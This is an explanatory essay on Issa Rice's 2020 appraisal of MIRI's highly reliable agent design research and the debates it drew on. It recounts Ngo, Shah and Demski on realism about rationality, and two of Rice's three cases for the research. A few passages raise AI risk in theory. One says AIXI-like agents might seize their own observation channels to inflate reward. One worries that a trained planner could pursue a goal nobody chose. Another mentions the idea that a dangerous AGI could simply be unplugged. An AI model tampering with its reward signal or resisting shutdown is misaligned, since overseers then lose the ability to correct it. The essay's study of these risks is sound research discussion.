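# Issa Rice's 2020 appraisal of the case for MIRI's highly reliable agent design research

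## What MIRI was researching and what Rice set out to sort

Highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) is a line of AI safety research aimed at a principled account of how an agent should reason and decide. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed the research and did most of it. MIRI's larger concern is alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, especially in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level or greater ability across most tasks.

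By 2020 people in the field had argued for years about whether highly reliable agent design (HRAD) research would help. On 22 June that year Issa Rice, under the username riceissa, published *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and on the AI Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work. Rice sorted the reasons for the research into three separate cases and asked which premise a critic of each case would have to reject.

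### Agents that are part of the world

MIRI's programme dates from a 2014 technical report by two of its researchers, Soares and Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted a formal understanding of why a system would behave well, because they did not trust testing to reveal what a very capable system would do outside the tests. They cite as a warning an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, set to produce an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. If the experimenters had simulated only the parts of the board that seemed relevant, the algorithm could not have found that solution. A search process running in the real world can use features of that world that the designers left out of their model.

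Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate the kind of formal understanding MIRI wanted of intelligence in general. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of every possible continuation and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but someone who knows about it can explain what a practical chess program is approximating, and therefore why a given shortcut ought to work.

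Two idealised models already offered a partial answer. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a method of prediction that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. It then drops the hypotheses that the observations contradict and predicts the next observation from the rest. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds action. At each turn, the agent chooses the output with the highest expected reward across the weighted hypotheses.

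No physical agent can meet the assumptions behind these models. Both place the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by a channel for observations and, in AIXI's case, another for actions. A real robot is part of its environment, so the heat of a room can damage its processor and a person can rewrite its code. Both models also require unlimited computation. AIXI's reward also depends on what the agent observes, not on the actual state of the world. Soares and Fallenstein expected agents that score well by this standard to seize control of their own observation channel, much as an employee paid according to a sales report might falsify the report.

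HRAD research is largely an attempt to do without such assumptions. Rob Bensinger of MIRI described it roughly that way in a passage quoted at length in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022), the paper that grew out of Rice's post. His examples of assumptions to remove are that the agent knows every deductive consequence of its beliefs, and that the agent and its environment affect each other only through stable channels whose workings are specified in advance. The 2014 report divides the work into four topics.

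**Realistic world-models.** An agent that is part of its environment cannot treat every program as a candidate world, because only worlds that contain the agent are possible. It also has to find the things it cares about in whatever model of the world it ends up with. Suppose its designers ask for as much diamond as possible and define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent models the world in terms of quantum physics, it needs a way to tell which parts of the model count as atoms.

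**Decision theory.** To choose well, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each of the actions open to it. But a deterministic program will in fact take only one of them, and nobody has pinned down the sense in which it "could" take the others. This becomes a problem when such a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent using standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying its own, and so defects, even though the copy is bound to make the same move. Stipulating that identical copies move together would handle this case, but Soares and Fallenstein ask what to say of an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or that matches the agent only 98 per cent of the time.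 They could cite some progress by Bárász and colleagues, who had written programs that read each other's source code and cooperate based on what they can prove about each other, without becoming exploitable.

**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Ordinary probability theory covers ignorance of facts about the world, but it assumes that a reasoner who knows the facts also knows everything that follows from them. Suppose a box holds an elaborate ball-and-lever machine with two exits. Someone could have the complete plans and still not know which exit the ball will come out of, because they haven't had time to work through them. Every real reasoner is almost always in this position, and MIRI wanted rules for assigning probabilities in such cases.

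**Vingean reflection** is named after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for humans to predict agents smarter than they are. An AI system that designs a more capable successor cannot vet it by working out everything it would do, because the successor would then not be more capable. The system has to trust it on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the system does, that the system's reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. This argument leads to inconsistency in formal logic, as follows from results going back to Kurt Gödel, and the researchers were looking for a replacement that does not.

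Soares and Fallenstein chose these problems because researchers could make progress on them immediately, few others were studying them, and the answers would help with building aligned systems rather than just powerful ones. They also wanted questions that people could not safely hand over to the AI systems themselves. One could perhaps ask a very intelligent machine for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning. Asking it to find "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" before anyone had worked out probability theory would be far riskier, since nobody could state clearly what the machine was to do. On their account, then, people need certain theoretical insights before they build such a machine, which explains much of why MIRI's supporters gave HRAD such priority.

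### The alternative: working on machine learning directly

Neural networks, the trained systems at the centre of most AI research by 2020, do not appear in any of those four topics. Other alignment researchers started from them. Rice's recurring example of that work is iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems with help from humans who are assisted by earlier AI systems. A person with a question too hard to answer alone breaks it into smaller questions, gives those to copies of the current AI system, and combines the replies into an answer. The developers then train a new system to give such answers on its own. That system becomes the assistant in the next round, which lets the person handle harder questions, and the process repeats. The hope is that human judgement will keep guiding every round, even when the questions are too hard for any unaided human to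 check the answers.

The proposal is to keep machine learning more or less as it is and find a source for a trustworthy training signal. This work can proceed without first settling what good reasoning is, or what it would mean for a deterministic program to have acted otherwise. If it works, much of alignment can go ahead before those foundational questions are answered. An HRAD proponent will reply that no one can tell whether it has worked until they are. Rice and Manheim include both approaches in a map of alignment research, along with value learning and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks). All four compete for researchers and money.

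### A disagreement about what the disagreement was

The arguments over HRAD took place partly in private and partly in forum threads, notably the comments on Daniel Dewey's 2017 assessment of MIRI's work and on Richard Ngo's 2018 essay "Realism about rationality". Academic journals had not settled them, since, as Rice and Manheim observe, none of the disciplines that HRAD touches had embraced the work or fully evaluated it. Participants also did not agree on what they were disagreeing about, which was a bigger problem than the scattered sources and one that a bibliography would not have solved.

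Rice kept working notes on the debate on a personal wiki, under the heading *Something like realism about rationality*. The heading includes "something like" because even the topic was in dispute. Rice considered several readings of the critics in the notes. Some may doubt that the research can ever produce the theory it is after, while others may grant the theory but doubt that it would help anyone align an AGI. Rice could not decide which of these views Dewey held. At one point Rice suspected that the real source of confusion was what "precise" and "imprecise" mean.

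Another page of the wiki, *Goalpost for usefulness of HRAD work*, records that the two sides also judged success by different standards. Advocates cited Alan Turing and Shannon, whose formal work clarified their subjects, and counted understanding the problem better as progress in itself. Critics pointed out that complete axiomatic descriptions had not so far been useful in AI. Both observations can be true, since nobody plays chess by building Shannon's full tree and the advocates never expected anyone to.

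Rice's post defines two strong positions. Someone with the pro-HRAD position thinks HRAD is the most important kind of technical alignment research and that "we're pretty much screwed if we under-invest" in it. Someone with the anti-HRAD position thinks it seems significantly less promising than other technical agendas, such as iterated amplification and other attempts to align machine-learning systems directly. Both positions are about how much priority HRAD should get, and Rice does not name the intermediate view that it is about as promising as the alternatives.

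Rice also sets aside a much weaker view in HRAD's favour, that the work is "interesting and doing more of it adds value". Wei Dai, who originated a decision theory that MIRI drew on, has defended decision theory research on similar grounds, arguing that it helps people understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures might fail. Dai did not rank it against other research. Rice and Manheim later included this view in their paper, but said it is easier to defend and less interesting, because it doesn't help anyone decide which agenda to fund. Omitting it from the post is reasonable, since a critic could accept the weak view entirely and still want the money to go elsewhere.

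### Worlds and cruxes

The post's method borrows from a technique called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds. If one neighbour supports a bridge toll and another opposes it, and each would switch sides if they were wrong about whether tolls reduce traffic, then the effect on traffic is their crux. Rice wanted to find cruxes for HRAD, but a crux depends on the argument someone is actually making. Showing that no exact theory of rationality exists would defeat the argument that MIRI will build an agent from such a theory, but not the argument that the research only makes people less confused.

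Rice describes several possible "worlds", each of which pairs one positive case for HRAD with the objections to it and yields one or more cruxes. Ngo's comment under the post gave some evidence that this exercise was useful. He wrote that on a couple of occasions he had criticised HRAD work and later realised that his criticism had missed what mattered to the people doing it. He put this down partly to the lack of a clearly stated position, which left critics to construct the case before they could rebut it.

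When Rice writes "I think we are in this world", Rice means that the case in question is the one that most motivates people at MIRI, and the one people are disputing when they dispute the value of HRAD. Rice is not endorsing the case. The quotations from MIRI staff that Rice collects under each case are likewise evidence of their motives. For example, Rice quotes Nate Soares as expecting HRAD to help with many kinds of failure at once, which shows what Soares believed but not whether he was right.

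Ben Pace, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, thanked Rice for the post but wrote that the heading "Why I think we might be in this world" had briefly confused him. He suggested "Links to where people have discussed being in this world" instead. A reply answered him by quoting the post's own definition. Under that definition, Pace's heading would suggest that the links lead to people arguing about what MIRI believes, but they mostly lead to people at MIRI stating their beliefs. Rice's heading was accurate, though a reader without the definition in mind could easily take it for agreement.

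One weakness of the definition is that it assumes critics are attacking the case MIRI holds. They may be attacking a case that MIRI does not hold, and Rice suspects this is true of the third and most ambitious case in the post. MIRI also may not hold a single case. Bensinger warned in a comment on the post that different MIRI researchers had different models of how the world was most likely to arrive at aligned AGI.

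## Realism about rationality and what makes a theory precise

The title of Rice's post refers to a debate that Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, started with an essay in September 2018. Ngo doubted the value of research like MIRI's, and he attributed his doubt to not sharing an outlook he thought was common around LessWrong. He called this outlook realism about rationality, by analogy with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts regardless of what anyone thinks. People had discussed the subject before, sometimes as "the intelligibility of intelligence", but they adopted Ngo's name for it.

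### Momentum and fitness

Ngo compared three properties that people use to describe and predict things: momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence. Physicists can write down equations for momentum and prove things about it. Fitness is just as useful to biologists, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought they never would be able to, because the equation would have to contain more or less the whole organism, its genes and its environment. A realist about rationality, in his sense, expects intelligence to turn out more like momentum than fitness.

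Ngo listed nine beliefs that come naturally to a realist about rationality. One is that a simple yet powerful theoretical framework describes intelligence in general. (AIXI doesn't count, for the same reason that physics doesn't count as a simple and powerful description of biology.) Others are that there is an ideal decision theory, that the evidence for a claim determines how confident one should be in it even with limited computation, and that having contradictory preferences is really bad even when it has no bad consequences. Ngo did not claim that all nine are false. He took mathematics' good record of describing the world as his starting point, but adjusted his hopes downwards for intelligence, where a realist would adjust them upwards.

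Ngo's main reason was that every known example of intelligence is messy, including human and animal brains, the concepts and inferences people use, and neural networks. Paul Christiano has also suggested that the details of good reasoning are messy. Ngo saw some evidence on the other side, since humans cope with many domains that evolution never prepared them for, which might mean that intelligence has a simple, general basis. But an animal can also thrive in an environment new to its species, and nobody concludes from this that fitness is easy to formalise.

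Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought the comparison with fitness was wrong. Fitness is the expected number of an organism's descendants, and biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. She wrote that one can expect a fairly simple theory of which continent shapes are possible, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Ngo replied that he could define intelligence just as easily, as expected performance on a broad range of tasks. That definition would let people measure intelligence, but he was asking for a model of how it works.

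Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, made a different objection in a 2020 review of the essay. He wrote that realism about rationality was not his crux, and that people who thought it was theirs were probably mistaken. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but this made little difference to his view of the research. Although fitness may be a messy notion, the theory of evolution uses it and explains what different animals have in common. Demski wanted a similar theory for agents. He compared MIRI to someone telling biologists that they should want to invent the theory of evolution, and its critics to people replying that biologists didn't need to know about evolution.

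Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter* and was one of MIRI's more persistent critics, rejected that description of his side. He replied that what makes animals fit is a fascinating question, but that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work would learn more by studying what happens when an animal takes one. He and Demski were both pessimistic about theory arriving in time to affect real AI systems. Demski worked on it anyway, largely because he was even more pessimistic about managing without it. So for at least one person at MIRI, the priority of the research depended more on the prospects of the alternatives than on any view about momentum and fitness.

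### Whether perfect rationality makes sense

In his reply to Demski, Ngo distinguished studying how a thing functions from studying its nature, two projects he had conflated in the essay. For example, people can learn how voltage, current and resistance are related in a circuit without knowing what electricity is. Once they know that it is a flow of electrons, they can also explain cases that are puzzling in terms of circuits alone. Ngo had thought MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, but Demski's review convinced him that MIRI was first trying to understand its nature.

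Ngo accepted that aim but doubted the method. MIRI seemed to him to work mainly by analyzing mathematically what happens as intelligence increases without bound. He put AIXI, decision theory and logical induction (MIRI's method for handling logical uncertainty) in this category. Einstein had made progress with thought experiments about the limit of increasing speed, but Ngo wasn't sure the same approach would have led anyone to evolution. That would have meant starting with organisms that live arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children, and he did not think such extreme cases of fitness made sense.

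He therefore proposed splitting the original idea into two hypotheses. One concerns how lawlike the best description of intelligence in practice will be. The other, for which he kept the name "realism about rationality", concerns whether the best theory anyone will ever discover will give intelligence a well-defined limit, a "perfect rationality". Someone could expect to find many laws of intelligence and still think the idea of a perfect reasoner is as confused as that of a perfectly fit animal. Ngo later added a note at the top of his essay recommending this comment as the better statement of his view.

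Demski agreed with some of this, and had lately been moving away from the ideal in his own work. But he thought Ngo had misread logical induction, which is meant for reasoners with limited computation and describes how they improve over time rather than setting a finished ideal. He saw MIRI's work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of their environment, as largely concerned with the same limits. He conceded that logical induction still requires massive computing power, because MIRI's approach was to start with idealised rationality and "drag it down to Earth".

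Ngo objected that this would achieve little if the starting point was incoherent. He suggested that if AIXI isn't useful to study, neither is AIXItl, a version with limits on running time and program length, though he warned that he knew almost nothing about AIXItl. Demski agreed that AIXItl was the wrong way to make AIXI practical, but he defended starting from an ideal. He said that Bayesian decision theory is even more idealised than AIXI, yet people have found it useful for handling gambles, doing statistics and thinking about their own biases. These examples are good evidence that an ideal nobody can meet may still be worth having, but weaker evidence that perfect rationality is a coherent idea, because a gambler can multiply stakes by probabilities without any view about what a perfect reasoner would be like.

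### Shah's argument from levels

Shah eventually tried to state the disagreement without the word "realism". He observed that people build complicated things by stacking abstractions, each of which lets its user ignore the details of the one below. His example was a line of code that adds two numbers, x + y. A Python programmer can assume the result will be the sum, because Python makes room for integers of any ordinary size. In C, a standard integer usually has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If x has that value and y is 1, the sum does not fit, and the result may be a large negative number or some other wrong value, so C programmers have to keep this overflow in mind and warn colleagues about it. Both programmers can ignore how the circuits add individual bits.

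Such caveats compound with each layer. If each layer of a system independently has a 90 per cent chance of behaving as the layer above assumes, a stack of two works 81 per cent of the time and a stack of ten about 35 per cent. Shah concluded that people can build many layers only on abstractions that give extremely precise and accurate predictions. A less precise theory still helps with matters it directly concerns. For example, someone who knows about evolution can explain why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective entirely in terms of selection among bacteria. By contrast, engineers could not have built a search engine without logic gates, but nobody could explain a search engine by talking only about logic gates.

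Rice's notes on the debate, *Something like realism about rationality*, set out Shah's case as three premises:

1. It is very hard to use relatively imprecise theories to build things two or more levels above them.
2. Real AGI systems are two or more levels above MIRI's theories.
3. MIRI's theories will always be relatively imprecise.

If all three are true, it will be very hard to use MIRI's theories to build a safe AGI. Shah said he held these views with weak confidence.

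Demski pointed out that biologists had built a significant theory, kin selection, on the concept of fitness. Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives even when doing so reduces their own expected number of offspring. In its simplest form, a gene for helping spreads when the relative's gain in offspring, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene that reduces its carrier's expected offspring by one and increases a sibling's by three will spread, since half of three is more than one. Shah replied that he had been ignoring this sort of theory, and that Ngo's essay would have been better without the fitness example. He said an abstraction may have a complicated input as long as people can estimate that input well in practice. This was a large concession, because fitness was Ngo's model of a concept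 that resists formal treatment, and on Shah's amended test a theory that uses it can still count as precise.

Daniel Filan, another participant in the thread, gave examples of people using clearly imprecise theories. Management advice appears to make companies in developing countries more productive, and the founders of the United States built a government on a theory of liberty that was far from complete. Shah answered that what was built in each case was only one level above the theory behind it.

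Demski also questioned whether safety requires exact prediction. He argued that confidence in computer security comes from an argument with few assumptions, each very likely true. A designer usually doesn't need an exact model of the attackers, and a system that relies on one is less likely to be secure. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. Because a trained neural network would be at least one level removed from the theory, he thought it would be hard even to state those assumptions and nearly impossible to be confident in them. Demski seems right that a safety argument can do without exact prediction. But "this network is pursuing the goal its developers intended" is a single, short assumption, and his account of security doesn't explain how anyone could conclude that it is very likely true.

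Counting the levels between a theory and AGI turned out to be difficult. Filan distinguished levels of abstraction above a theory from levels of implementation below it. A decision theory might rest on logical induction, and a theory of how several agents cooperate might rest on the decision theory. Running any of this also requires a learning algorithm, which needs numerical software, which needs hardware. Filan thought most of the lower levels were unproblematic, except for machine learning, which Shah said was the only one that worried him. As Shah understood MIRI's plan, its theory would change how researchers do machine learning, which would lead to safe AGI. He admitted that these steps were not exactly layers of abstraction, but he thought the same principle applied.

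In software, an error in one layer can break every layer that relies on it. But if a result from MIRI only gives a machine-learning researcher a better idea of what to look for, later steps may not depend on the result being exact, and Shah would need another reason to expect failure. He made an exception for ideas that bear directly on AGI. His example, in a comment under Rice's post, was clearing up the claim that people could "just unplug" a dangerous AGI, which he thought was important and counted as one level away. He had the impression that most HRAD work was more remote.

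Kosoy had earlier argued that the relevant level depends on the danger. An aircraft designer who fears that the wings will break needs mechanics, and one who fears an explosion needs chemistry. She traced the danger from AI to a very general property of optimisation, which is that a system pursuing an imperfect measure of a goal tends to achieve the goal itself poorly. If she is right, people need the general theory to deal with the danger, however many layers of engineering separate that theory from the finished machine.

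Shah asked Demski whether there is a theory of rationality "sufficiently precise to build hierarchies of abstraction". He guessed that there isn't and that Demski would disagree, and Demski accepted this as their crux. Neither had strong evidence. Shah noted that theories of why deep learning generalises had not produced useful error bounds for its main successes, and he expected no better from a theory of agents. Filan was more hopeful because the work was already so mathematical.

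In the notes, Rice guessed that MIRI's staff would object to different premises. Demski would reject the premise that the theories must stay imprecise, while Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, would more likely deny that an imprecise theory is of so little use. Rice also suspected that Shah needed a fourth premise, that even a precise theory is hard to extend to AI systems that weren't built using it. For example, a complete theory of how to design an agent might be of little help in understanding an agent produced by training. Rice treated this as a separate argument for Shah's conclusion, so a defender of HRAD would have to answer it as well as refute one of the other three premises.

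### Rice's definitions and Manheim's objection

Rice kept Shah's term "levels of abstraction" from this exchange and coined "levels of indirection" for the steps from HRAD to machine learning and from machine learning to AGI. Rice defined a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels of either kind, and an imprecise theory as one that can scale to at most one. In more intuitive terms, Rice described precise theories as rigorous and exact, like pure mathematics and physics, and imprecise ones as more like economics and psychology.

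Taken literally, Rice's definition of "imprecise" as "unable to reach two levels" makes Shah's first premise, that an imprecise theory cannot reach two levels, true by definition. Shah had meant an empirical claim, that theories without very accurate predictions don't support tall structures. Filan's examples were relevant to that claim, but they could not refute the premise under Rice's definition, because a theory of government that supported two levels would count as precise. The definition also makes the first premise redundant. The premise that MIRI's theories will stay imprecise now means that they will never reach two levels, so the conclusion follows from that premise and the claim that AGI is two levels away.

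The definition also creates a problem for anyone at MIRI who is content with an imprecise theory. They would have to believe either that AGI is only one level away or that a theory can help people align a system without "scaling" to it. Rice's looser description avoids this problem, but it distinguishes theories by a different property. Rice classifies economics as imprecise, though much of it is highly mathematical.

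David Manheim, who later wrote the 2022 paper with Rice, objected to the definition for another reason. He argued in a comment under Rice's post that extra levels of abstraction are a drawback, because any abstraction from an exact model loses predictive power. Physicists can move between quantum theory and Newton's because they understand the system well enough to know how much accuracy they lose. Ngo's example of momentum illustrates this. Newton's formula, mass times velocity, is slightly wrong, and relativity shows by how much. At low speeds, the fractional error is about half the square of the ratio of the object's speed to the speed of light. For the Earth, which moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, that is five parts in a billion. An engineer who knows this can use Newton's formula and build on the result.

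Manheim thought economists were in a similar position with the model of perfectly rational agents. They know the model is wrong, but they can begin to say by how much. By contrast, he called behavioural economics partly useless because its practitioners cannot quantify their errors and so cannot build models of whole markets.

His proposal is better than Rice's definition in at least one respect, because it makes Shah's first premise a substantive claim again. If a precise theory is one whose errors people can measure, whether such theories reach further than others is a question of fact. The proposal also fits Filan's earlier point that a computer keeps working when some of its transistors fail because its designers allowed for a certain rate of failure. MIRI could then start from ideals that no real agent meets, provided someone could work out how far a trained network departs from them.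 Shah had already told Filan that he would be surprised to see useful bounds of that kind.

### Ngo's change of mind

In a comment under Rice's post, Ngo took a position closer to MIRI's than his essay had suggested. He was "very excited" about conceptual work aimed at imprecise theories of rationality and intelligence, and he thought this put him in the first of Rice's three cases, in which becoming less confused is enough to justify the research. But he disliked the idea of using precise technical research to reach an imprecise theory. He wanted HRAD to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic, though he didn't know how many HRAD researchers would disagree.

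In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast episode hosted by Filan, Ngo said that people did not yet understand what general intelligence really is or how to pin the concept down. That leaves open whether they ever could. By the autumn of 2025 he had reversed his position. The occasion was a defence of MIRI-style theory, *Agent foundations* (2025), in which Alex Altair, a researcher in the field, wrote that he found it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to his work. A critic replied at length and quoted Ngo's old arguments in support.

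One of the quoted passages came from an exchange about astronomy. A reader of Ngo's 2018 essay had imagined two groups studying the planets, one convinced that they must move in circles and the other that no simple rule would ever fit. The first group was wrong about circles, but its successors found the answer. Ngo replied that planets were a convenient example. He said that if sociologists were asking what makes people happy, the group looking for elegant equations might spend a long time on unjustified simplifications while those running experiments made progress.

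Ngo answered the critic under Altair's post between mid-September and mid-October 2025. He wrote that he had changed his position "dramatically over the last few years" and now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he would need to reread the essay to see exactly how close. He also thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics, the reverse of what he had said about sociologists. He endorsed another commenter's description of a rich field of study that already includes Turing on computation, Gödel on logic and Darwin on evolution, and said he would add game theory to it.

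When a reader asked for a write-up of the change, Ngo had no full account and pointed to related posts. In one of them, *Defining alignment research* (2024), he had argued that the usual line between alignment research and work on making AI more capable was confused, and that people should support research that explains deep learning in a principled way. A more specific reason appears in the research he took up after leaving OpenAI. He sees so many similarities between the parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries that he expects one theory of agency to hold at every scale.

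Ngo does not think the standard theory, on which an agent maximises its expected utility, can be that theory. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever has the greater weight, and if the weights are equal it doesn't care how the cake is divided. Yet two people can split a cake fairly by having one cut and the other choose, and each does best by following the procedure. He wants a mathematical theory of agents as coalitions of smaller agents that bargain in ways like this, and that are themselves made up of still smaller agents.

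In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo has since written of "deep, principled theories of intelligence out there waiting to be discovered", and of economics, sociology and politics as sources of evidence for technical alignment. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists his focus as agent foundations, the field he set out to criticise in 2018. One reader of his research plan expected current neural networks to be "kludgy messes" without the neat structure of subagents he hopes to find in them, which is close to the objection he once made. Ngo hopes the theory will eventually help people monitor AI systems, but has said he would pursue it even if he expected no such use. He has therefore changed his mind about whether the theory exists, but his return to realism does not commit him to the claim that HRAD is the most important kind of alignment research.

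## Three cases for the research and the premise each critic rejects

Rice found three ways to defend the claim that HRAD is the most important kind of alignment research, which needs more support than a belief that intelligence has laws. In all three, the research makes people less confused about how agents reason, and people who stay confused will probably get alignment wrong. Rice also lists the same benefits for each: AGI builders could avoid, detect and fix safety problems, predict or explain them, state the alignment problem more clearly, and be satisfied that an AGI is doing what they want. The cases differ in what the research has to produce. The first doesn't require a precise theory, the second requires a theory good enough to build an agent with, and the third requires one good enough to predict any agent.

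### Why other research is not supposed to be enough

All three cases include the premise that other ways of gaining clarity, such as iterated amplification, "don't decompose cognitive work enough". Rice does not explain the phrase, and the complaint seems odd because iterated amplification consists of breaking questions into smaller ones. The most likely reading comes from a distinction that Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, drew in 2017.

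Taylor distinguished a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand, from its subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers do not understand as an algorithm. One of her examples was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its designers understood how it searched ahead through possible moves and how it trained by playing against itself, but not how its trained network picked out promising moves. The network may have been predicting each move's consequences in some way that nobody had programmed.

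She then set out the worry behind HRAD. The first AI systems powerful enough to decide the world's future will be good at predicting the consequences of actions and planning accordingly. If AI development continues as usual, this skill will arise in a subsystem. A planner that arises this way will probably have a goal that nobody chose, and could cause a catastrophe if it is very powerful. HRAD researchers hope to find the principles of good planning so that designers can put the planning at the top level. On this reading, iterated amplification divides the question but leaves a trained network to answer each part, and any planning the network does remains hidden.

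Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted her account, was most sceptical of its first step. AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves without any conception of the physical world, and he thought the first very powerful systems might also plan only within certain domains. Nate Soares made a different correction. He expected that people could build a highly capable system without understanding good reasoning, and that such a system would be much harder to align. He said he would be less worried if that understanding were necessary.

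Taylor herself thought nobody had clearly argued that decision theory and the other topics on MIRI's list were the right ones for finding these principles. She also noted that a system whose planning is fully understood still needs the right goal. So the premise about decomposition, if true, is a reason to study how good reasoning works, but MIRI's approach to studying it needs a further argument.

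### First case: becoming less confused

The first case is that the research can succeed without producing a precise theory, or any final theory. MIRI calls its aim deconfusion. *2018 update our new research directions* (Nate Soares, 2018) describes this as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, Soares was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty, he could think sensibly about infinity because he had learned concepts that mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out. People can pass deconfusion on to each other, so he didn't have to work out those concepts himself.

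Soares also gave an example from AI. Intuitively, nobody needs to fear that a Go program will take over the world, even on an enormous computer, because it reasons only about a board. But Soares could not say what reasoning about the world consists of. A hunter-gatherer who thinks spirits fill the forest is badly mistaken about the world, yet is plainly reasoning about it in a way that the Go program is not. Someone who wants to know when an AI system becomes dangerous would like to understand this difference, and might be able to do so without an equation.

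Rice's evidence that this case motivates MIRI is mostly remarks by its staff. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that any technique people could use in a safe AI would have a core simple enough to fit in three paragraphs, and that the complicated parts of the theory would not carry over. Abram Demski worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about the things people call rationality and decision theory, and AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while he was. He did not believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world". Soares expected that a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would happen if one acted differently) would help with deception, unstable goals and several other problems at once.

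In the fourth source, *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger denied that MIRI studied decision theory in order to make AGI systems "decision-theoretic". He argued that engineers might build a reasoning machine by trial and error without understanding probability theory, much as evolution produced humans who reason about probabilities. But the engineers would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or to find the root cause when something went wrong. He compared the research to discovering that gravity follows an inverse square law, which looks nothing like building a rocket but makes building one vastly easier.

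Rice noticed that Bensinger's analogies hint at the second case, since probability theory and the law of gravity are both precise theories. Rice contrasted these analogies with the examples in MIRI's 2018 update, several of which involve no mathematics. One is the confusion of people in 1998 who answered worries about AI by saying that "we could just unplug it". Soares thought a fourteen-year-old could now skip that confusion by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In a plainer statement that Rice did not quote, Soares wrote that the point of working on agent foundations is to give future developers an unobstructed view of the problem, not to produce solutions that directly tell anyone how to build an aligned AGI. That statement and Demski's make the first case the best supported of the three as an account of MIRI's motives.

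Rohin Shah rejected the first case by denying that an imprecise theory is enough, but he made an exception for ideas about AGI itself, such as "just unplug it". Soares's question about what it means to reason about the world seems to deserve the same exception, while a result about logical uncertainty probably does not. Shah's objection therefore applies only to particular topics, and a critic has to apply it one topic at a time.

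A critic can also accept the value of deconfusion but look for it in other research. Rice and Manheim mention machine-learning safety and cognitive psychology as possible sources, and Richard Ngo wanted more cognitive science. Rice remarked that the disagreement may then be more about the other research than about HRAD. Soares's answer to at least some of these alternatives was that an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made major progress on robustness. Results in decision theory could not confirm this forecast about machine learning.

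### Second case: building an agent from the ground up

In the second case, deconfusion comes with a theory of rationality precise enough for people to build an AGI from the ground up. They could use whatever methods are safest, mainstream or not, and someone with a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, should be able to feel confident that the result is aligned. The theory could also help people predict roughly what machine-learning systems will do, though it is not meant to give precise predictions. Similarly, someone who understands chess can predict, without seeing a strong program's code, that it will take an undefended queen.

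Rice had less evidence that MIRI accepted this case. The evidence is mostly a comment in which Demski said he expected people to be able to build agents this way at some point. Rice and Manheim acknowledge that he was not necessarily saying he was working towards it. They also cite Yudkowsky's 2006 remark that successfully building AGI would take enough mastery of rationality to make a rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands", but he was talking about AI in general, not safety. Rice added that MIRI's favourite precedents, Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and James Clerk Maxwell, all produced precise theories.

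The 2018 update contains some support that Rice did not mention. One of MIRI's new projects was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. Soares wanted new foundations designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align, which sounds a lot like building from the ground up. But he presented this work as parallel to the older agenda.

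In a comment under Rice's post, Bensinger wrote that the first and second cases both sounded approximately right. He restated them as the claim that people can use mathematics to understand reasoning better, which will probably improve their informal descriptions of it and reveal that some of their concepts were wrong. He had not checked this description with MIRI's researchers. In his version, the precise work is a means to better informal understanding. This is closer to the first case and is also the route that Ngo disliked.

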